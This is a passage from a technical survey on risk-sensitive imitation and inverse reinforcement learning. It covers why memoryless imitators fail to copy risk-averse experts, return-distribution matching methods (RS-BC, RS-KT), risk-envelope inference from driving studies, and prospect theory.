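Suppose a task has two steps. The first costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, regardless of what the agent does. At the second, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. The state at the second step is the same whatever the first step cost. The gamble costs 1.2 on average, so a risk-neutral agent always takes it.

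The expert wants a low average cost but never lets the total exceed 12. If the first step costs 0, they gamble, because the worst possible total is 12. If it costs 10, they take the sure cost, because losing the gamble would bring the total to 22.

The expert gambles on half of all visits to the second step. A memoryless imitator can learn only this overall rate, so it gambles half the time regardless of the first step's cost.

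| Total cost | Probability for the expert | Probability for the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.025 |

The expert and the imitator both have an average cost of 6.6, but the imitator's cost reaches 22 on one job in 40. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 14.5, compared with 12 for the expert.

No single probability of gambling lets the imitator match both the expert's average cost and its CVaR. If the imitator gambles with probability p, its average cost is 7 − 0.8p and its CVaR is 12 + 5p, so it matches the expert's average only at p = 0.5 and the expert's CVaR only at p = 0.

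GAIL would not change this imitator, because the imitator takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. Lazzati and Metelli explain that most of the field uses memoryless policies because, for any policy that uses memory, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same average cost.

### What the agent has to remember

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) proved in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* that an agent minimising CVaR needs only one number in addition to the current state, rather than its full history. They start from the same threshold formula for CVaR that RAIL uses. For a fixed threshold ν, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which its total cost exceeds ν. Once it has accumulated a cost of c, the total will exceed ν by as much as the remaining costs exceed ν − c. The agent therefore needs to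 know only the current state and ν − c, the part of the threshold that is left.

Adding this remainder to the state turns the task into an ordinary decision problem. Bäuerle and Ott solve it for each starting threshold, then pick the threshold that gives the lowest CVaR. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use the same construction and call the remainder a budget.

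In the two-step job, the best threshold at α = 0.1 is 12. If the first step costs 10, the agent has 2 left before it exceeds the threshold. The sure cost uses up exactly 2, while the gamble has a one in ten chance of going over the threshold by 10. If the first step is free, the agent still has all 12 left, and neither option can exceed that. Both options then give the same CVaR, and the expert picks the one with the lower average cost.

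Some attitudes to risk don't require memory. The entropic risk measure is (1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × total cost)), where a larger β means more aversion to high totals. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, note that memoryless policies are enough to minimise it in ordinary Markov decision processes. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so an earlier cost of 10 multiplies the average for both remaining options by the same factor and can't change which is lower. In the two-step job, an entropic agent with β below about 0.09 always gambles, and one with a higher β always takes the sure cost.

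The need for memory also depends on whether the agent applies its risk measure to the total cost or recursively, one step at a time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024) organise their survey, *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, around this distinction. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), minimising the CVaR of the total cost may require a history-dependent policy, while step-by-step measures don't. A step-by-step agent considers only the costs still to come. At α = 0.1 the gamble has a CVaR of 12, so this agent takes the sure cost of 2 even after a free first step. Its average total cost rises to 7, and its worst total is still 12.

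Human experts probably take the past into account. Muni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, cite findings from behavioural economics that people are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience when they decide. Standard imitation learning assumes that experts do neither, and Muni and colleagues show that it therefore can't capture every policy that is optimal for a risk-sensitive expert. Lazzati and Metelli's *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that such experts are likely to base their choices on the reward they have accumulated so far.

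Roboticists already build imitation learners with memory, for example with recurrent neural networks. Lazzati and Metelli point out that roboticists usually do this because the robot's sensors don't show everything relevant about its surroundings. Risk creates a need for memory even when the agent can observe the whole state.

### Matching the whole return distribution

Lazzati and Metelli propose that the learner should match the expert's entire return distribution, and call the problem return distribution matching. The learner looks for the policy π that minimises

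W(return distribution of π, return distribution of the expert),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. For total costs, this distance has a simple interpretation. Sort each policy's outcomes from cheapest to most expensive, compare the two costs at each rank, and average the differences. In the two-step job, the expert pays 12 at the most expensive 2.5% of ranks and the imitator pays 22, which contributes 0.025 × 10 = 0.25. Adding up all the ranks gives a distance of 1.4.

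A small distance therefore guarantees a similar average and a similar tail. The average cost covers all ranks, so if the distance is ε, the averages differ by at most ε. CVaR covers only the worst fraction α of ranks. The whole difference may fall within that fraction, so the CVaRs differ by at most ε/α, the limit given in the previous section. RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL require the designer to choose a level α, but this isn't necessary here because the limit holds at every α.

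Lazzati and Metelli prove that a memoryless policy can fail badly at this task in only three steps. In their example, restated in costs, the first step sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. The second step costs 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and both lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses a cost of 0 or 1. The expert chooses 1 if the second step cost 0, and 0 otherwise, so their total is always 1. A memoryless policy must choose 1 with the same probability q in either case. Its total is 0 with probability (1 − q)/2, 2 with probability q/2, and 1 otherwise. Its average distance from the expert's total is therefore 0.5 for every q.

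The expert in this proof behaves oddly. Always taking 0 at the end would give a total of 0 or 1, which is never worse than the expert's total, so no coherent risk measure would favour the expert's policy. But a sensible expert can cause the same difficulty. In the two-step job, every memoryless policy is exactly 1.4 away from the expert, however often it gambles.

### Why an exact match is too much to ask

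Total variation is a stricter measure of distance because it ignores how close the totals are to each other. It is half the sum, over all possible totals, of the absolute difference between the expert's and the learner's probabilities of that total. If the expert's total is always 12 and the learner's is always 12.01, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, while their Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

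Lazzati and Metelli proved that matching an expert in total variation can require a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows the costs and the environment's dynamics. In their example, the expert takes the same action at every step until the last, then chooses one that depends on the whole sequence of states. Each combination of state, action and step costs a different power of ten, so every trajectory has a unique total cost. Matching the probabilities of the total costs therefore requires matching the probability of every trajectory.

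The learner can only guess what the expert would do after a sequence it hasn't seen. With S states and H steps, there are (S − 1)^(H−1) equally likely sequences. A learner with one trajectory fewer than that still misses more than a third of the sequences on average, and its expected total variation distance is at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. With 11 states and 11 steps, this is true even with almost ten billion trajectories. The wrong guesses barely affect the Wasserstein distance, because the costs at the last step are tiny.

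### Remembering a rounded total

Lazzati and Metelli proved that a learner can match the expert's return distribution exactly with a policy that depends only on the current state, the step number and the total cost so far, even if the expert remembers more. At each combination of these, the policy takes each action as often as the expert does, averaged over all the histories that lead there.

The number of possible totals can still be enormous if every trajectory has a different one. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the cost of each step, which in their setting lies between 0 and 1, to the nearest multiple of θ. Over H steps, this leaves about H/θ possible totals. Each step's rounding error is at most θ/2, so a total is off by at most Hθ/2. This error counts twice, once when the expert's costs are rounded and again when the learner's rounded costs are converted back, so the learner's return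 distribution is at most Hθ from the expert's. With five steps and θ = 0.05, this limit is 0.25. Halving θ halves the limit but doubles the size of the table that stores the policy.

### RS-BC counts what the expert did at each total

Risk-sensitive behaviour cloning (RS-BC) needs the expert's trajectories and the cost function, but not the environment's dynamics.

1. The program rounds the cost of every recorded step and computes the running total at each point in each trajectory.
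2. For each combination of state, step number and running total, it counts how often the expert took each action.
3. The learner's policy takes actions with those frequencies. Where the data contain no example, it chooses at random.

This is ordinary behaviour cloning with the running total added to the state. In 100 recordings of the two-step job, there would be about 50 visits to the second step with a total of 0, all followed by the gamble, and about 50 with a total of 10, all followed by the sure cost. RS-BC would learn from these to copy the expert perfectly.

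Lazzati and Metelli proved that, leaving out constants and logarithms, RS-BC comes within ε of the expert's return distribution with high probability after at most

S × A × H⁶ / ε³

trajectories, where A is the number of actions. The best known bound for matching the average cost alone is S × A × H³ / ε². Doubling the number of steps thus multiplies the RS-BC bound by 64 and the standard one by 8. These are upper limits, and RS-BC may need far fewer trajectories in practice. Lazzati and Metelli suspect that the extra factor of 1/ε is unavoidable but are less sure about H⁶.

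### RS-KT matches the histogram of totals

Risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions (RS-KT) also requires the exact probabilities with which each action leads to each new state.

1. The program adds up the rounded costs of each expert trajectory and makes a histogram of the totals.
2. It considers all policies that depend on the state, the step number and the rounded total, and finds the one whose return distribution is closest to the histogram.

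For the search in the second step, the program can describe each policy by its occupancy measure over states with the running total attached. The return distribution and the environment's dynamics then become linear equations, and the Wasserstein distance can also be written in linear form. A standard linear-programming solver can find the optimum, and the program computes the policy from the solution.

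RS-KT needs at most about H²/ε² trajectories, regardless of the number of states and actions, because it uses the demonstrations only to estimate a distribution over a single number. By contrast, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the number of trajectories standard imitation learning needs can grow with the number of states, even when the learner knows the dynamics.

RS-KT saves this much data by ignoring how the expert reached each total. If two routes have the same cost distribution, nothing in RS-KT favors the one the expert drives. This is fine if the cost function includes everything the expert cares about. If it leaves out, say, noise near a school, RS-KT may send the car past the school, while RS-BC would still tend to follow the expert's route.

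### Simulations

Lazzati and Metelli compared both methods with behaviour cloning and with MIMIC-MD, a standard method by Rajaraman and colleagues that uses known dynamics. For each setting they generated 50 random environments, each with a random expert. They varied the number of trajectories from 20 to 10,000, drew three sets of demonstrations at each size, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's return distributions. The table gives the average distance with 10,000 trajectories. In all but the last row, the expert's choices depend on its history.

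| Setting | RS-BC | RS-KT | Behaviour cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2 states, 20 steps | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 50 states, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 2 states, 5 steps, coarse rounding (θ = 0.5) | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2 states, 5 steps, memoryless expert | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

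In the first setting, as the data grew from 300 to 10,000 trajectories, behaviour cloning's error fell only from 0.072 to 0.068, while RS-BC's fell from 0.022 to 0.005. More data can't fix a policy that is unable to represent what the expert does. The gap was wider with 20 steps, which give the expert's past more opportunity to affect its actions.

Giving the learner memory can increase its error when the expert doesn't use memory. With a memoryless expert and only 20 trajectories, behaviour cloning had an error of 0.085 and RS-BC 0.102, because RS-BC splits the same data among more situations.

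RS-KT did worse than RS-BC in every row, mostly because of rounding. When Lazzati and Metelli set θ small enough to remove the rounding error in the 20-step setting, RS-KT's error with 10,000 trajectories fell from 0.041 to 0.011. RS-KT's advantage should appear in large environments. They tested this with 300 states, where RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 trajectories, hardly better than its 0.169 after 20. The linear program was too slow to run RS-KT, so they measured the error of its histogram, which was 0.043 after 300 trajectories, and argued that RS-KT's error is at most twice that.

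The experts in these tests were randomly generated rules that turn a history into action probabilities, with no goal and no aversion to risk. The simulations therefore show that the methods can copy behaviour that depends on the past, but not how much real drivers or traders rely on the past.

### When the learner doesn't know the costs

RS-BC and RS-KT work with tables of states and actions, so they suit small, finite problems but not tasks like steering a car from camera images. They also require the expert's cost function, which imitation learners usually lack. This is more reasonable in finance, where the costs are sums of money and only the trader's attitude to risk is unknown.

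If the costs are unknown, the learner can try to match the expert's return distribution under every possible cost function. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, if the dynamics are known, about S × A × H³ / ε² trajectories contain enough information to do this. But they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy. Without the costs, the learner can't compute a running total, so it may have to remember its entire history. The problem is easier if the cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as time and fuel, with unknown weights. The learner can then keep a running total of each feature, although the table grows quickly with the number of features.

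Distributional inverse reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues' method from the previous section, learns the costs from the demonstrations by looking for cost distributions under which the expert dominates the learner, meaning that the expert is no more likely than the learner to exceed any cost threshold. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance, and anyone who prefers lower costs would choose the dominant policy, whatever their attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues measure how far the expert is from dominating the learner by comparing sorted outcomes, as the Wasserstein distance does, but counting only the ranks at which the expert's cost is higher. They argue that just matching the two distributions leaves out the central idea of inverse reinforcement learning, that the expert should do better than the learner under the recovered costs.

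Training repeats three updates. A critic network learns to predict the distribution of the learner's total cost. The program then adjusts the policy to reduce a risk measure of that distribution, usually CVaR. Finally, it adjusts the cost distributions to reduce violations of dominance, with a penalty for moving far from a prior guess. Because the method has no simulator, it evaluates the learner's actions in the states that the expert visited, which may differ from those the learner would reach.

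Wu and colleagues tested whether their method can recover the spread of outcomes as well as their average. In a small grid world, one goal had a fixed payoff and the other a variable one. From ten trajectories in which a risk-averse agent chose the fixed payoff nine times, their method identified both goals and the high variance of the second. A Bayesian method that matches only averages missed the variance. They also inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an arena and compared them with dopamine levels, which neuroscientists regard as a reward signal. The correlation between the averages was only about 0.3. In a test on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, replacing the dominance loss with one that matches averages cut performance from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the worst variant they tried and 1 is the best.

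Restricting the learner to memoryless policies can distort the costs it infers. Under the true costs of the two-step job, the expert's cost is higher than the coin-flipping imitator's at some ranks and lower at others, and the dominance violation is 0.7. A cost function that is zero everywhere has no violation. A learner limited to memoryless policies would therefore get a better dominance score from this false cost function than from the true one.

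## How can an expert's attitude to risk be inferred from its actions?

RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL need a designer to choose the risk measure, and matching a return distribution copies the expert's outcomes without explaining them. A learner that could describe the expert's attitude to risk could predict what the expert would do on a new road or with different odds. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues proposed a way to infer this attitude from the expert's actions. Singh and colleagues developed the method further.

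Their method, risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the expert minimises a coherent risk measure, without assuming which one. Every such measure is the highest average cost over a risk envelope, so the expert chooses the action u that minimises

the maximum, over all distributions q in P, of the average cost of u under q.

The learner has to find the expert's envelope, P. P can range from the true distribution alone, for a risk-neutral expert, to the set of all possible distributions, for an expert who considers only the worst outcome. The only restriction is that P must have flat faces, so that a computer can describe it by a finite list of corners.

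### Why a set of probabilities?

An older way to describe caution transforms the costs but not the probabilities. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* uses a utility function, a curve that converts each total outcome into its value to the expert. When the curve is drawn over costs, a cautious person's gets steeper as the costs rise. If a commuter squares each cost before averaging, the safe road scores 100 and the fast road scores 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 3,600 = 203.75, so the commuter takes the safe road.

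*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice between betting on an urn with a known mixture of colours and betting on one with an unknown mixture. Most people prefer the known mixture, whichever colour wins. Applying a curve to the costs can't explain this preference, because every bet has the same two outcomes and only their probabilities differ.

Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even though the people making them act in a deliberate and orderly way. A risk envelope accounts for these choices. Suppose a losing bet costs 10 and a winning bet costs nothing. A bet on the known urn, which is half red and half black, then costs 5 on average. If the person thinks the fraction of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst average cost of betting on either colour there is 7, so they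 prefer the known urn. The wider the range, the more they will pay to avoid the unknown urn.

Singh and colleagues also object that, with utility curves, a slight aversion to moderate losses implies an absurd aversion to large ones. This applies to the entropic risk measure from the previous section. For example, an agent that minimises entropic risk and refuses a coin flip to lose 10 or win 11 must also refuse every coin flip on which it could lose 77, however much it could win. Coherent measures avoid this but have the opposite weakness. Because doubling every cost doubles the assessed risk, an expert who accepts a coin flip to lose 10 or win 20 must also accept one to lose 10 million or win 20 million. Many people would take the small bet and refuse the large one.

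People may not generally dislike unknown odds. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 people and found the usual aversion when the bets offered moderately likely gains. When the bets involved losses or lower probabilities, most people were indifferent to unknown odds or preferred them. A car crash is an unlikely loss, so aversion may be a poor assumption for driving. No risk envelope can describe a person who prefers the unknown urn for both colours. The worst average cost would have to be below 5 for each colour, which would require every r in the envelope to be both above and below 0.5.

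### How one action narrows the possibilities

Suppose a driver follows a car that will either carry on or brake, and chooses a gap u between 0 and 10. If the car ahead carries on, a long gap wastes time, so the cost is u². If it brakes, a short gap is dangerous, so the cost is (10 − u)². The learner knows these costs but not the driver's envelope, and observes a gap of 4. The cost of that gap is 16 if the car ahead carries on and 36 if it brakes.

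1. The program looks for beliefs that would justify the action. At the driver's best gap, a small change in either direction can't reduce the worst-case cost. So the envelope must contain a distribution under which the average cost is flat at u = 4. If q is the chance of braking, the average cost is lowest at u = 10q, so the only candidate is q = 0.4.
2. Among all the candidates, the program finds the one that gives the observed action the highest average cost. In this case, that cost is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24.
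3. The program discards every distribution that would give the observed action a higher average cost. Since 16(1 − q) + 36q is more than 24 whenever q is above 0.4, it discards all of those values.

The third step is valid because the candidates included the driver's own worst-case distribution, or a blend of several that tie for worst. The driver's worst-case cost is therefore at most 24, and no distribution in the envelope can give a higher cost.

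This observation gives an upper limit on q but no lower limit. The driver might be certain that the chance is 0.4, or might consider anything from 0 to 0.4 possible and plan for the worst. Finding the lower limit requires a situation in which braking is the better outcome. Suppose the driver must follow the car wherever it goes, and both will avoid a toll of 100 ahead if the car brakes and turns off. The car carrying on is now the worse outcome at every gap, so the driver plans for the lowest chance of braking they consider possible. If they keep a gap of 1, the same three steps discard every q below 0.1. Together, the two observations show that the envelope lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

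With three possible outcomes, the set of all probability distributions is a triangle, and each observed action cuts off a piece along a straight line. With four, the set is a pyramid with triangular faces, and the cuts are flat planes. Both shapes are simplexes. The first step may now have many candidates, so finding the most costly one is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Taking the most costly candidate can make the cut looser than necessary. Singh and colleagues tighten it by searching only the part of the simplex that earlier cuts have left.

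The remaining region is an outer approximation, so it always contains the expert's true envelope. A learner that plans with it may consider distributions that the expert has ruled out, so it never rates a plan as less risky than the expert would. In a simulated test with three outcomes, ten state variables and five controls, the approximation was close to the true envelope after about 20 observed actions. Prediction errors on new situations fell sharply after ten.

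### What the convergence theorem requires

Singh and colleagues proved that, given enough demonstrations, the learner predicts the expert's action exactly at every state in a region. The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The learner knows the expert's cost function, and the expert always acts optimally for their own envelope.
- There are infinitely many demonstrations, and their states are dense in the region, meaning that some demonstration comes arbitrarily close to every state.
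- For each outcome, the cost is strictly convex in the action, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl. It must also vary continuously with the state and keep rising as the action becomes extreme.

The theorem is about actions, so the learner's final envelope may be larger than the expert's. For example, if the driver never comes to a toll road, the learner may never find the lower limit of 0.1. It will still predict every gap correctly on ordinary roads but could fail on the first toll road.

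The convexity assumption excludes many everyday decisions. The commuter's choice between two roads, for example, has no slope to examine, and how much the learner can infer from it depends on which road the commuter takes. If the chance of a crash is q, the fast road costs 5 + 55q on average, which exceeds the safe road's 10 when q is above 1/11. A commuter who takes the fast road shows that every q in their envelope is at most 1/11, so the learner can discard all higher values. A commuter who takes the safe road shows only that some q in the envelope is at least 1/11, so the learner can't discard any values. For costs that aren't convex, Singh and colleagues still guarantee an outer approximation but leave convergence as an open problem.

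The expert must also be optimal, because the program never restores a value of q once it has discarded it. If the driver inattentively drifts to a gap of 1 on an ordinary road, the program discards every q above 0.1, and later gaps of 4 will not bring them back. Similarly, Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that if an expert switched from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through the demonstrations, their method would still classify the expert as risk-averse.

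Many demonstrations repeat what earlier ones have shown. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the learner request the demonstrations most likely to reveal a new boundary of the risk envelope.

### When the costs are unknown as well

A learner usually has to infer the expert's costs along with the envelope. Singh and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as delay and damage, with unknown weights. Multiplying all the costs by the same number doesn't change any choice, so they can require the weights to add up to 1.

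The difficulty is that the average cost now depends on each probability multiplied by each weight. If braking is twice as likely or damage matters twice as much, damage from braking makes the same contribution to the average. A linear program can't handle products of unknowns, so the method treats each product as a single unknown. For example, suppose the chances of carrying on and braking are 0.6 and 0.4, and the weights on delay and damage are 0.25 and 0.75. The four products are then

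| | Delay | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Brakes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The program's cuts rule out some of these tables, and the learner can predict actions directly from those that remain. To separate the two parts, the learner adds up the rows to get the probabilities and the columns to get the weights.

This separation is exact only if the program has found the true region of tables and each corner of that region is a table of products, in which every row is a multiple of the others. The linear program doesn't enforce this. It would also accept a table with 0.25 and 0.35 in the top row and 0 and 0.40 in the bottom row, which has the same totals but doesn't come from any pair of probabilities and weights. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the corners are close to tables of products and all give similar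 weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

In some situations, no amount of data can separate an expert's beliefs from the weights it gives to different outcomes. Suppose delay matters only if the car carries on and damage matters only if it brakes. A driver who gives delay and damage equal weight and believes the chance of braking is 0.4 keeps a gap of 4. A driver who believes the chance is 0.25 but gives damage twice the weight of delay keeps the same gap. Their gaps will match on every such road, although they would react differently to news that the true chance was 0.3.

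Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by using moments when the outcome is already known. Once the car ahead has started to brake, the driver faces no uncertainty until that car's next manoeuvre. The learner can use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer the cost weights from the driver's response, and then infer the envelope from what the driver did before the outcome was known.

### Planning for several manoeuvres

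Real driving involves a series of decisions. Both papers divide the time around each of the leading car's manoeuvres into a "prepare" phase, before the driver behind knows what the leading car will do, and a "react" phase, once the driver knows. A cautious driver might drop back while preparing and close the gap while reacting.

If the leader has four possible manoeuvres, the driver needs a plan for reacting to each, but the recording shows only one of these plans. When the driver looks just one manoeuvre ahead, the program can work out the other three plans, since each is an ordinary planning problem with no uncertainty. When the driver looks two or more ahead, each missing plan depends on further uncertain events and therefore on the unknown envelope. The conditions that define the cuts are then no longer linear, and the problem becomes intractable.

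Singh and colleagues therefore replace the cuts with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the envelope and weights that make the observed actions most probable. They fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and learn how far to move each face inwards. They also restrict the driver to a short menu of typical control sequences, which a clustering program extracts from the training data. To assess each sequence, the program starts with the last manoeuvre and works backwards, applying the risk measure at each stage to the costs still to come. It then assumes that the driver chooses a sequence with probability proportional to

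exp(−β × assessed cost of the sequence).

A larger β means the driver chooses lower-cost sequences more consistently. At β = 1, the driver is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a given sequence as one whose assessed cost is higher by 1. An occasional mistake therefore makes the best-fitting envelope only slightly less probable, whereas a cut would rule it out.

This version loses both guarantees. The fitted envelope may leave out distributions that the driver takes seriously, so a learner that uses it can be less cautious than the driver. There is also no proof that more data would lead to correct predictions. Because the risk measure applies only to future costs, the model can't represent a driver who becomes more careful after a costly start, the kind of behaviour that required memory in the previous section.

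### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Majumdar and colleagues first tested the version based on cuts. Ten people used a joystick to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the car randomly kept its normal speed, sped up, slowed down, moved left or moved right. The participants knew the five options but not their probabilities, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next manoeuvre. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. The baseline was a risk-neutral model that averaged costs using the true probabilities.

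One participant dropped well back before each manoeuvre and then closed in again. For this driver, the average error in predicting the distance to the leader was 6.7 with the risk-sensitive model and 9.1 with the baseline. The risk-sensitive model still underestimated how far the driver would drop back. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the driver may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down, because it rarely did. The leader had a 2.5% chance of slowing down at each manoeuvre, so a one-minute practice session had nearly an even chance of including no slowdown.

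The risk-sensitive model did better than the baseline for eight of the ten participants. For participant 9, its error was 11.6, against 5.6 for the baseline. The inferred envelope covered almost the whole simplex, so the model predicted the behaviour of someone preparing for almost any outcome. An outer approximation fails in this way when the data produce too few useful cuts. This error cancelled most of the gains elsewhere, and the average error over all ten participants was 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the baseline.

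Singh and colleagues ran a more realistic study with the maximum-likelihood version. Ten people drove in a commercial simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants again knew the manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Each drove for a minute to get used to the simulator, a minute to provide training data for the model and a minute to provide test data.

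The model had a planning horizon of two manoeuvres, with 15 possible control sequences for the first and 5 for the second. Its cost function had six features: being too close to the leader, being too far behind, a difference in speed, jerky acceleration, being out of line with the leader and leaving the road. The envelope had an upper and a lower limit for the probability of each manoeuvre. The risk-neutral baseline used the same features and horizon, but with the true probabilities.

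The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model's prediction errors were lower than the baseline's. Negative numbers mean the baseline did better.

| Participant | Distance to leader | Forward speed | Sideways position | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
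| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |

The distance error fell for everyone, by 10.6% on average. The sideways figures matter less because both models' errors were small, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres for position. The results have no error bars, and each person had only one test drive, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

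The largest improvement was for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. In the inferred envelope, the chance of braking ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, while the true chance was 0.3. Participant 4 stayed about three car lengths behind and had a narrow envelope with no clear bias towards any manoeuvre. The two models did about equally well for this driver, as they should for someone who is risk-neutral.

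### What the fitted envelopes got wrong

For participant 2, the baseline clearly beat the risk-sensitive model at four moments. Twice, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about one manoeuvre too early. It also predicted too little acceleration once, and too little braking near the end of the drive. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to overfitting, since one minute of data had left a very wide range for the chance of braking. All four errors occurred when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a collision was unlikely. When the gap was less than four lengths, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89, while the baseline predicted that the driver would most likely move closer.

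Participant 5's envelope is harder to interpret. It gave a very low probability to the car in front braking and left a wide range for it accelerating, yet this driver often braked in advance. Singh and colleagues explain the driver's braking as an attempt to keep a safe distance under uncertainty, but it would be odd to slow down for fear that the car in front might speed away. The model still predicted this driver's movements 13% to 14% better than the baseline, which suggests that an envelope can improve predictions without plausibly describing what the driver thinks.

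The fitted cost weights give mixed support to the idea that a risk-neutral model accounts for an expert's caution by overestimating costs. For participant 5, the weight on being too close to the leader was about 2.5 times as high in the risk-neutral baseline as in the risk-sensitive model, which fits that idea. For participant 2, it was only half as high in the baseline. Singh and colleagues describe participant 2's two sets of weights as extremely similar and argue that adjusting the costs alone could not have produced the risk-sensitive model's improvement.

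The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from modelling attitudes to risk. The baseline assumes that drivers know the true probabilities, although nobody had told them. A risk-neutral model with freely fitted probabilities might have captured some of the same behaviour, but neither study tested one. Such a model would have used a single distribution, so testing it would have shown how much the envelope improves on a single distribution.

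Both studies used hand-picked features and a leader that did not respond to the driver behind it, whereas drivers on a real road respond to each other. Majumdar and colleagues add that their countdown bar probably affected the results. Without it, cautious drivers might have kept a constant large gap instead of dropping back before each manoeuvre.

### Predicting a driver and replacing one

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field's founders wanted to infer rewards from behaviour both to model how people and animals learn and to build an agent that performs well at a task. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning serves these two purposes unequally. A self-driving car that shares the road with participant 2 needs to predict that this driver will keep a long gap and brake early. As long as the situation stays similar, the prediction is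 the same whether the driver overestimates the chance of braking or knows the odds and is very cautious.

A car that drives on participant 2's behalf would inherit the same envelope and act as if the leader were likely to brake. In the simple gap example, an envelope from 0.5 to 0.85 leads to a gap of 5, which has a cost of 25 whatever the leader does. If the true chance of braking is 0.3, a gap of 3 has the lowest average cost, 21. The driver may gladly accept the extra 4 in return for certainty, or it may be the result of a mistake.

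The method would copy a dangerous mistake just as closely. A driver who thinks the leader has at most a 0.1 chance of braking keeps a gap of 1. The average cost is again 25, but the cost is 81 when the leader brakes, compared with 49 at a gap of 3.

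## How are known human biases about risk modelled and corrected?

A risk envelope can describe a driver's caution without showing whether that caution is a mistake. To correct a mistake, a learner needs a model of it, such as prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky proposed this theory in *Prospect theory* (1979) to describe how people actually choose, after finding that people underweight merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones. Tversky and Kahneman revised it into cumulative prospect theory and estimated its parameters in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992).

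### Reference points, losses and decision weights

Prospect theory changes both the outcome values and the probabilities that a risk-neutral agent would use to compute an average. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as the status quo. Under the 1992 median estimates, a gain of x is valued at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88.

The exponent makes the difference between losing 10 and losing 20 feel larger than that between losing 110 and losing 120. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. When offered an even chance of losing $100 or winning some other amount, the median participant wanted the win to be at least $202.

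People also replace each probability p with a decision weight, based on the function

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

where δ is 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. For losses, a probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.04, 0.05 becomes 0.11, 0.5 becomes 0.45 and 0.95 becomes 0.85. Rare losses therefore count for too much and likely ones for too little.

The 1979 version of prospect theory transformed each probability separately, so splitting one outcome into many similar ones could inflate its total weight. Suppose a 5% chance of a crash is divided into ten slightly different crashes, each with a 0.5% chance. Each gets a weight of 0.025, for a total of 0.25, while a single 5% crash gets only 0.11. The cumulative version ranks losses from worst to mildest. It applies the weighting function w to the probability of the worst loss, then gives each milder loss the amount by which w rises when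 that loss's probability is added to the running total. The ten crashes then have a total weight of 0.11, the same as the single crash.

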